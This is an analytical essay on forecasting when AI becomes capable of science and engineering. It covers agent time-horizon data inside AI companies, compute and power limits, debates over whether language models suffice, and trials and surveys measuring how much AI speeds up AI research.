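OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed at jobs its researchers give them. An AI classifier estimated how long each job would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful jobs that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

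In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to estimate the agents' time horizon. On jobs that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than on average over the seven months. From Epoch AI's rule of thumb, Naam estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol should have had a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long.

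Google then published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

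Some of the gap comes from how people measured the two horizons. METR times newcomers, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert, and that alone could account for most of a 33-fold difference. The longer figure was also converted from the index, because METR has not measured the newest models. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible jobs, or tools that don't work. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for these flaws and says his conclusions barely change, though such adjustments matter a lot near an 80% success rate. If one job in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

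OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of longer jobs. Between March and October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on jobs of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer jobs in October than on the shorter ones in March. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, so the horizon doubled about every five months. This estimate is very rough because it uses only two points a month, but it is close to the pace on METR's tasks.

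The 50% horizon inside OpenAI seems to have grown quickly while the 80% horizon grew slowly. Agents may have become much better at hard jobs without becoming much more dependable on easy ones, or researchers may now delegate different jobs. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself warned that a change in the jobs delegated may explain part of the improvement. The figures exaggerate progress if researchers increasingly hand over jobs that suit agents, and understate it if they hand over harder jobs of the same length. The kind of work matters, since agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

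The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Naam criticises, had anticipated part of his objection. He credits its forecasters with saying that benchmark times and real working times might differ greatly. They allow for this by requiring a very long horizon on METR's tasks before they expect AI to replace human programmers. In April 2026 Kokotajlo required a horizon of one year at 80% success, down from three years. He and his colleagues acknowledge flaws in METR's trend but consider it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Requiring a long horizon answers the objection if the gap between benchmarks and real work stays about the same size, but not if it keeps growing.

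A forecast can also start from Naam's figures. From 16 minutes in October 2026, a working year is about 13 doublings away. AI would reach it in early 2031 if the doubling time were four months, and in spring 2034 if it were seven. It would take until after 2035 only if the doubling time on real work were longer than about eight and a half months. The nearly flat 80% figures from January to July are consistent with a doubling time that long, while the 50% figures suggest a much shorter one. A few more reports from OpenAI, with the same kinds of job in each, would help show which set of figures better predicts future progress.

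### Why progress may slow around 2030

Much of the past improvement came from using more computing power, which cannot keep growing at the same rate for long. Todd estimates that the price of computing has historically fallen about 30% a year. The computation used in the largest training run has grown 3.6-fold a year, so the cost of that run has risen about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2026, then at this rate the largest would cost about $40 billion in 2030 and $4 trillion in 2035. The $1 billion is only an illustration, but starting with a tenth of that would delay the same costs by only two and a half years. *METR Time Horizons* similarly estimates that continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

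Power takes longer to supply than money. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre programme, had 0.3 gigawatts of capacity operating in April 2026, and a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* projects that it will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. If capacity kept growing at that rate, about threefold a year, for another six years, Stargate alone would reach roughly 8,000 gigawatts, more than twice the average output of all the world's power stations today. More efficient chips would reduce the need for power, but efficiency would have to improve far faster than it has so far to make up the difference.

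Chips may already be scarce. According to Todd, the price of renting computing power rose about 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of decline. The increase could be a temporary effect of the sudden popularity of coding agents. If prices stay high, each dollar will buy less computation than the past trend suggests, and spending will reach its limits sooner.

Training data could also become a limit, because the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly than training runs have. Developers can replace some of that text with automatically scored practice tasks, but mainly in mathematics and programming. A shortage of text would therefore probably slow AI progress in the rest of science more than in the subjects the benchmarks cover.

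None of these limits seems close enough to stop progress in 2027. According to Infobae, METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold the company back over the next twelve months, though METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

If spending stopped growing in 2030, progress would slow but not stop. Chips would still get cheaper, so the same money would buy about 1.4 times as much computation each year. If training methods also kept improving threefold a year, effective computation would grow about 4.3-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold recently. It would then double about 60% as often as before. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to six and a half, and one of seven months to eleven and a half. The slowdown could be greater, because researchers need computing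 power for the experiments that lead to better training methods.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI would nearly reach a year-long horizon by the end of 2030 even from Naam's starting point, so the slowdown would come too late to matter much. If it doubles every seven months, the slowdown would delay a year-long horizon from spring 2034 to spring 2036.

For these reasons, some people inside AI companies have described their forecasts as bimodal, according to *METR Time Horizons*. They expect AGI either during the rapid growth in computing or many years later. Suppose STEM-capable AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 3% chance each year after that. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2035 is then 44%, compared with 61% if the annual chance had stayed at 10%.

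If 2030 ends without such AI, she should give it only a 14% chance of arriving in the next five years, while someone who expected no slowdown would say 41%. Her estimate for 2100 would fall much less. Seventy years at 3% a year still give an 88% chance, so her 2026 estimate for 2100 is 92%. That estimate would drop to about two thirds only if she believed the annual chance would fall to 1% after 2030 and stay there for the rest of the century.

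## Whether language models suffice or a new kind of system is needed

The measured trends come almost entirely from LLMs. Extrapolating them to 2035 assumes either that LLMs can become capable of science and engineering or that whatever replaces them will improve about as fast. Steven Byrnes, Thane Ruthenis and Yann LeCun all think LLMs will not become capable of original science. Byrnes and Ruthenis still see a substantial chance of AI that can do science and engineering by 2035, because they expect somebody to find a better method.

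### Three routes and one formula

LLMs might become STEM-capable with more training and better scaffolding. If they fall short, people might discover a new paradigm on their own, or LLMs might speed up AI research enough to bring about that discovery sooner.

Let *a* be the chance that the LLM route succeeds by 2035, and *b* the chance that a new paradigm succeeds by then if the LLM route does not. The total is

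P = *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

If *a* is 0.32 and *b* is 0.25, the total is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.25, or 49%. LLMs account for about 65% of that total (0.32/0.49).

The 65% matches an estimate that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave in 2025. He thought that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the key paradigm, counting LLMs trained further by reinforcement learning. He could hardly imagine going above 90% or below 30%. By AGI he meant AI that fully automates AI research. That is somewhat easier to achieve than STEM-capable AI, so the chance that LLMs will be the key paradigm for STEM-capable AI should be a little lower.

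His 65% doesn't determine the total probability. The total would be 15% if *a* were 0.10 and *b* 0.06, and 92% if *a* were 0.60 and *b* 0.81, with LLMs accounting for 65% of it in both cases.

People often misjudge *b* because they forget that it is conditional on LLMs having failed despite hundreds of billions of dollars a year in spending. In that case, the problem is probably harder than it looks today, and researchers have weaker AI assistants than they would if LLMs had succeeded. But they also have money and colleagues that used to go to LLMs. François Chollet, a prominent critic of LLMs, has argued that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years by drawing the field into LLM research.

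One participant in a 2025 forum discussion put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if LLM progress stalled. He reasoned that the price of the computation a brain performs in a lifetime had recently fallen to roughly $200,000, so many groups could now afford to experiment at that scale. His estimate is close to the 0.25 in the example.

The 0.25 covers discoveries made with and without LLMs' help. For instance, people might have a 15% chance of success on their own, and LLMs might enable success in 12% of the cases where people alone would fail. The total chance would then be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.12, or about 25%.

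### Can an LLM learn a new concept?

Byrnes, who studies how the brain's way of learning might carry over to AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the human cortex runs a fairly compact algorithm that can learn to do science, and that nobody has worked out what it is. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks nearly all of it runs this one algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

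This is a good argument that a new paradigm is possible, but it doesn't show that LLMs will fail. In the March 2026 discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes explained why he thinks they will. His reasons concern *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while working.

Most LLMs are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each pass produces one token, a word or part of a word, which the model adds to the text before the next pass. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout, so anything new it learns while working has to be in the *context window*, the text it can take into account at once.

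Byrnes proposes an experiment. Train an LLM on data from which every trace of linear algebra has been removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it to extend the subject. He predicts that it would fail, for these reasons:

1. The concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is.
2. Understanding the sentence therefore takes a series of steps, and one trip through the layers allows only a limited number.
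3. The model can write notes, but on the next trip it has to make sense of those notes from scratch, with the same weights and the same number of layers.
4. A human student succeeds because weeks of study change her brain. If she could send her notes back to herself before the course, they would be as baffling as the textbook.

A respondent disputed the third step. Each token the model writes carries the result of the last layer back to the first, so a long chain of notes allows far more steps than a single pass through the layers. He argued that a model could learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that its own early layers can absorb quickly. He agreed that current models would fail the experiment and that the process might be very inefficient, but he doubted that automating AI research requires learning on this scale, since models already learn statistics, programming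 and deep learning in training.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, but the Riemann Hypothesis proof provides some relevant evidence. The Lean code is about 17 million lines, far longer than any context window, and nobody could have typed it by hand in a few months. Claude presumably wrote most of it, building on earlier results that it could no longer see in full. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's own notes are nearly useless to it. Lean makes such notes unusually safe to use, though, because a model can apply an earlier result without understanding it and the checker will reject any misuse. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say whether it contains new concepts or an enormous number of steps using old ones. If the proof needs a new concept, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

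He also expected LLMs to do badly in unusual private codebases, where much of the important information isn't on the internet. OpenAI's internal figures partly support this, since its agents did far worse at writing code for the systems that run its models than at monitoring training runs. But the agents' unaided success on the longest jobs at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months. That is faster improvement than his argument would suggest, unless OpenAI trained the agents on its own code or gave them easier jobs.

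#### Changing the weights

Byrnes's argument applies to a model whose weights stay fixed, but developers can change the weights. They could let a model work for a month, collect what it wrote, and train the next version on the useful parts. Monthly retraining may be frequent enough, since people usually take months to develop new scientific concepts. Byrnes accepts that this might work, but says the learning would come from the program that repeats the training, not from anything the LLM had learned to imitate. That distinction matters much less to a forecast than to his thesis, because a modest addition to existing training still counts as part of the LLM approach.

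Researchers are working on quicker versions. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the LLM's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. In any such scheme, it is hard to keep adding new knowledge without damaging the old.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes wide disagreement among informed people in 2025 about how hard continual learning would be to achieve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. No company seems to have publicly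 shown one by early December 2025.

AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or spreadsheets. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. The spending does suggest that companies don't expect human-like learning very soon. But teaching a model a skill in advance gives it to millions of copies, an economic advantage that human training lacks, so a company might do this even if each copy could learn the skill for itself.

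For many jobs, notes may be an adequate substitute for continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a small test in which models had an irrelevant note about an apple in their memory. Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentioned it. The post predicts that better use of notes and longer context windows will make this kind of memory quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Notes would help an AI remember what it tried last week, but it's less clear that they would help it think in terms of a concept it has just invented.

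### Competence outside the training data

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that people misread LLMs' uneven performance. He thinks a model is good at particular tasks whose solutions are in its training data, and at very similar tasks, rather than at whole subjects. It fails at other tasks that any person with the same skill could do. In his view, more training adds to the tasks a model can do without producing general ability.

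Two measurements fit this picture well. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR estimated it at about a tenth, so the model failed many short tasks as well as long ones. Whether GPT-6 Astra solved an Erdős problem also depended much more on which problem it was than on luck. But the same is true of human mathematicians, so the pattern is only weak evidence that LLMs lack general ability.

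Ruthenis also made predictions in March 2025, and several have since been tested.

| Prediction | Later results |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check | Mostly right so far: the largest gains are in mathematics and programming, and research agents still judge their own results badly |
| LLMs will stay poor at keeping long projects on track | Mostly wrong on well-specified tasks, where horizons went from 40 minutes to at least 16 hours in sixteen months; less clear on real work |
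| Elaborate scaffolds will yield almost no improvement | Wrong on ARC-AGI |
| Reports of AI innovation will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Mixed |
| LLMs will probably not "solve" mathematics | Still true, but much less secure |

The record on innovation is mixed because humans did some of the most important thinking behind the best-known results. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents to find its Navier–Stokes solution. But Quanta Magazine traces a long line of human research that led up to it, and Scientific American quotes Tristan Buckmaster crediting the key ideas to the mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Some experts also think the proof uses a loophole, because it depends on a feature that the official problem allows but they would exclude. The result resembles the kind Ruthenis predicted, in which people had already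 found the promising direction.

Other results resemble it less. Kakaes also reports that an LLM found a complex structure for the six-dimensional sphere after mathematicians had failed to find one. OpenAI got most of its October results by running one fixed procedure on thousands of problems, so nobody can have supplied the decisive idea for each. These results show that LLMs can invent arguments and constructions. They don't yet show an LLM founding a field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, but very few scientists do that either. STEM-capable AI has to match capable scientists, and Ruthenis sometimes sets a higher standard for innovation.

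He allowed for one exception, which was that if LLMs solved mathematics, the rest of his forecast might not hold. In a later set of scenarios he narrowed this exception, arguing that LLMs could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent, because they can keep more in view than a person and recall obscure theorems from every field. He made this change before the Riemann proof, so he wasn't making an excuse after the fact. But the change does make his position harder to test, because the most impressive results of 2026 no longer count much against it.

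LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, sees a different weakness in LLMs. He has long argued that text contains too little about the physical world, which people learn about by watching and acting. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, reports that LeCun thinks deep learning may still produce the first AGI, though not in the form of an LLM. In September 2026, LeCun was still calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy.

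LeCun's objection is stronger for household robots than for science. People who are blind from birth can become excellent scientists, so a mind doesn't need visual experience to reason well about the world, although blind people do have touch, hearing and a body. STEM-capable AI may also leave manual work to technicians. If LeCun is right, LLMs should lag most in judging experiments with physical apparatus, and their performance in mathematics is very weak evidence about that ability.

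### ARC-AGI and the software around the model

Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player must work out the controls and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them.

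Johan Land scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 with a scaffold he built around existing models. He did not train a new model, so the existing models could already score at least that high with enough well-organised attempts.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Changing how the software stored and presented the history of play removed nearly all the failures.

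This weakens Ruthenis's argument that if LLMs had any general ability, even the crude scaffolds of early 2023 would have revealed it. A better harness can evidently reveal a lot of ability that a plain one misses. The result is also evidence against a strong reading of Byrnes, because each game requires the player to learn unfamiliar rules while playing, and Astra did so with fixed weights.

However, the games are much simpler than linear algebra. A player can learn a game's rules in minutes, whereas a new branch of mathematics has many layers of concepts. Games also give quick, unambiguous feedback. The near-perfect score therefore shows that fixed weights are enough for shallow learning, but not whether they are enough for learning a new subject in depth. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

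Better scaffolding may not fix everything. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested already had an elaborate scaffold and still gave up on ideas too early. Scaffolding helps most when a model loses track of information or needs several tries, but it helps much less if the model can't tell which try was good.

The standard harness is the right one for measuring progress between models. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% in the spring of 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September. The better harness matters more for forecasting what AI can do, since a laboratory that wants a scientific result will use the best software it has. Comparing one model's score under the standard harness with its successor's under the better one overstates how fast the models themselves are improving.

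### LLMs that are only just good enough

In April 2026, Greenblatt moved towards the view that language models suffice. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% chance of completing some software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas.

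The Riemann proof is roughly the kind of achievement he described, though it probably needed more ideas. Ruthenis had stressed the same limit a year earlier, that results must be easy to check. They agree about where LLMs are strongest but disagree about whether that strength is enough to automate AI research, much of which consists of programs and experiments that can be scored numerically.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, thinks LLMs may not have to be good at science to lead to an AI that is. A system built on an LLM trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP might be clumsy and expensive, with a scaffold that keeps retraining variants of the model for each new task. But if it were barely good enough to do AI research, it could within another year or two develop a sensible architecture that does the same work far more cheaply.

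Nesov is unsure whether this will happen, but he claims that nobody can be confident it won't, because no known argument settles what a model of that size could do. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in about 2031, so the experiment he has in mind is still years from complete, and limits on money and electricity could delay it. The AI agents of mid-2026 were good at the engineering in AI research but bad at the judgement it requires. A search for a new architecture would need both, though a wrong judgement matters less when each idea takes an hour to test than when it takes a year.

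Byrnes expects LLMs to be no more important to the discovery of a new paradigm than earlier research tools such as search engines. The same essay used the Riemann Hypothesis to show that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time despite a million-dollar prize for finding it. Seventeen months later, a mathematician working with an LLM proved the hypothesis. His point about hidden ideas still stands, but the example now also suggests that LLMs can help find them. The analogy is imperfect because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, while nobody can write down in advance what a new paradigm should look like.

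### How long a new paradigm would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander tries to estimate the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will typically last about *t* more. In the law's usual mathematical form, the chance of lasting at least another *s* years is *t*/(*t* + *s*).

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote. The median wait for an equally important advance is therefore nine years. The chance of going three years without one is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes within three years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010 on his list, so an advance of that size has a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance of coming within about five. He thinks these waits are too long, if anything, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

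The same formula gives an advance as big as the transformer a 50% chance of appearing by 2035, nine years from now, and one as big as deep learning a 36% chance (9/25). By 2100, the chances rise to 89% and 82%.

These are the chances that an important advance appears. *b* also requires that the advance be the one science needs and that somebody turn it into a working system. If building that system takes three years, the 50% falls to 40%. If the advance has a 60% chance of being enough, the result is 24%, again close to 0.25. The 60% is a guess, and so is the choice of which past advances to count. Alexander's list includes reasoning models in 2024, and someone who counted those as a comparable advance would expect the next one in about two years.

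Ruthenis prefers to assume that a breakthrough has the same chance of happening each year, however long people have waited. This assumption and Lindy's Law can give similar answers over a decade. They differ more by 2100, because under Lindy's Law each year without a breakthrough makes one less likely the next year, which leaves a larger chance that it never comes.

#### From the first papers to a working system

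The three years of development may be too short. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Byrnes points out that LLMs went from an obscure idea in 2018 to gold-medal mathematics in 2025, which almost nobody in 2018 would have believed. A critic replied that after those seven years LLMs still weren't AGI. If a new paradigm took as long, people would have to discover it by about 2027 for it to matter by 2035. Alexander answers that scaling up took most of the five years before ChatGPT, and that a company with today's data centres could skip much of that.

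Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive that LLMs can't, it will need only zero to thirty person-years of further work to surpass humans in nearly everything. He also expects one gaming graphics card to be enough to train it to human level. He expects this because he thinks the essential algorithm is compact, so most of the difficulty lies in finding it.

Greenblatt objected in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* that a simple idea can still take years to get working. A thirty-page guide could explain most of how modern LLMs work, yet they took a long time to develop. He expects the first version of any new paradigm to be weak and inefficient, running on huge clusters and perhaps combined with LLMs. More than a year before anyone can train such a system on one graphics card, he thinks, somebody should have a much larger one that automates big parts of AI research.

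Another participant supported Greenblatt by arguing that evolution works through small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that are useful separately. A critic answered that people copying a finished steam engine piece by piece might see nothing move until they added the last piece. Historical evidence supports Greenblatt, because most technologies worked badly before they worked well, and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill. But a pattern that holds for most technologies doesn't rule out the exception Byrnes describes.

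If Greenblatt is right, a forecaster who sees no sign of a promising new method by 2033 should reduce *b* sharply. If Byrnes is right, she should reduce it only slightly, because the decisive papers might still come in 2034.

Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's Law, that companies have no reason to bet on a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects companies to try the proposals they already have, and progress to resume at about the old rate after a few months of confusion. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 forum discussion, gives this argument some support. One participant shortened his forecast after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, because it showed that companies can change their methods when the old ones stop producing gains.

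But o1 was an LLM with a new kind of training, so it shows only that companies can find ways to improve LLMs. Replacing the core learning method in "a few months" would be very fast, and researchers may not already have a suitable proposal. Alexander's prediction remains untested because LLMs have not stalled since he wrote his essay.

### Effects on the 2035 and 2100 estimates

Byrnes and Ruthenis have both given rough dates, which can be turned into values of *a* and *b*. Byrnes usually says AGI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. If the chance is spread evenly over that range, counting from mid-2025, 28% of it falls before the end of 2035. Ruthenis guessed 5 to 15 years in March 2025, which gives 58% by the same method. In his later scenarios, he gave a 15% chance that LLMs are already generally intelligent or will become so. Byrnes gives no such number but admits he could be wrong, so 5%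 seems fair for him.

| View | LLM route by 2035 (*a*) | Another route if LLMs fail (*b*) | Total by 2035 | Share from LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with Greenblatt's 65% share | 32% | 25% | 49% | 65% |
| Byrnes | 5% | 28% | 32% | 16% |
| Ruthenis | 15% | 58% | 64% | 23% |
| LLMs can never suffice, with *b* as in the first row | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Ruthenis is one of the strongest critics of LLMs, yet his total is the highest in the table. Doubting LLMs therefore leads to a low figure for 2035 only if one also believes that a replacement is far away. That belief needs its own evidence, and critics who confidently give late dates seldom offer much.

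Results since 2025 suggest that Ruthenis's 15% estimate for LLMs is too low. Scaffolds turned out to matter, LLMs can now complete much longer well-specified tasks, and they have contributed to original mathematics. His 58% estimate for other routes looks too high. It requires a discovery to be made and developed within nine years, and it rests on his impression that few ideas are missing. Because these errors offset each other, his total may be more accurate than either estimate.

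The disagreement about LLMs matters much less for 2100 than for 2035. Suppose LLMs have a 40% chance of ever sufficing, and a new paradigm has a 75% chance of succeeding by 2100 if they don't. The overall probability is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 85%. Someone certain that LLMs can never suffice would still estimate 75%, whereas the same certainty lowers the 2035 example from 49% to 25%. A critic of LLMs who gives a low probability for 2100 has to argue that people won't find any other method in 74 years, even though the human brain shows that at least one exists.

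## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Even if LLMs never become good at original science, they can help people build STEM-capable AI sooner. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI assistance than without it. With a speed-up of 2, a company makes two years' worth of unassisted progress in one year. Nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without AI, so every published figure depends on an estimate of that speed.

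A randomised trial gives the best estimate of that missing rate. METR has run two, but they studied open-source programmers rather than AI researchers. Evidence from inside AI companies does cover AI researchers, but it has no control group, and the companies decide how much of it to publish.

### Trials with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers thought AI was saving them time, and on average they overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points.

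METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It brought back ten of the original developers and recruited 47 others, and the 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 experienced | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
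| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both later intervals include zero, so the trial did not establish that AI helped. METR thinks AI probably did help, and by more than these figures suggest, because many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

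Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts her total time from 110 hours to 92, or by 16%. If she leaves the tenth task out of the trial, it will find no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more developers away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited. METR is redesigning the study, but the problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer programmers will agree to work without it.

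### What technical workers report

Surveys reach people who would never join such a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much AI increased the speed of their work and, separately, its value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour may have saved a week, but if she would never have spent a week on it, she has gained much less than a week of research. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

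Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was running at the time, found that AI slowed developers to 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey and the trial covered different people, and the survey measured value rather than speed. But if respondents exaggerate today's gain by the same factor (1.3 divided by 0.84), a reported gain of 2 times is actually about 1.3 times.

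METR has several reasons to doubt the survey's results. Its own staff, who know how badly people misjudged AI's effect in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR inspected the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

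### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work their models do. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude produces a "large majority" of the company's production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic had earlier put the share at over 80% for May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

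Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the job than writing code. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means doing most of a piece of work while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models overrate AI's contribution.

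The share of work Claude does differs from how much it speeds up the staff. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any human time and gave no help with the rest, the staff would finish their old workload in 74% of the time, or 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, since Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, since supervision takes time.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every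 eight hours of human work, whereas in June the agents' total was still below the humans'. It also reports that by mid-August, among researchers who used coding agents, median model use was over $600 a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users exceeded $7,000.

These figures measure how much OpenAI puts into research, and the benefit could have grown much more slowly. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its researchers had also gained more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone. The agents still did little high-level planning. OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to slow progress as they take up more of its researchers' time.

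### From more code to faster progress

If AI lets a company write eight times as much code, its research speeds up by less than eight times, partly because the company was already writing its most valuable code. Thomas Kwa gives his estimate of the benefit in the title of a note for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The e² suggests that he took the natural logarithm of 8, which is about 2.1.

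The total value of code grows logarithmically if the value of the next piece halves whenever the total amount doubles. Suppose the company used to write one unit of code, and at that point additional code was worth 1 per unit. Going from one unit to eight then adds about 2.1 in value, whereas seven equally useful units would have added 7. If the original unit was worth 2 in all, because the first programs were essential, total value rises from 2 to 4.1, so writing eight times as much code roughly doubles the value of the programming.

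Even that is not a doubling of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, written when the best public models had 80% time horizons of a little over an hour, lists three reasons why the gain shrinks along the way:

1. Engineering is only part of what researchers do.
2. Their labour is only one input to better training methods. The other main one is computing power for experiments.
3. Better methods account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

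The post estimates a speed-up of about 1.2 times. As a rough illustration, if AI raises the useful work of the whole research staff by half, and labour and experiments matter equally, methods improve √1.5, or about 1.22, times as fast. If methods provide 70% of progress and the other 30% continues as before, overall progress is 0.7 × 1.22 + 0.3, or about 1.16 times as fast.

For most of 2026, an outsider could reasonably have estimated that AI was making AI research 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

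### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a much higher estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied scores for unreleased models, the history of training efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model use, mostly for analysing the data.

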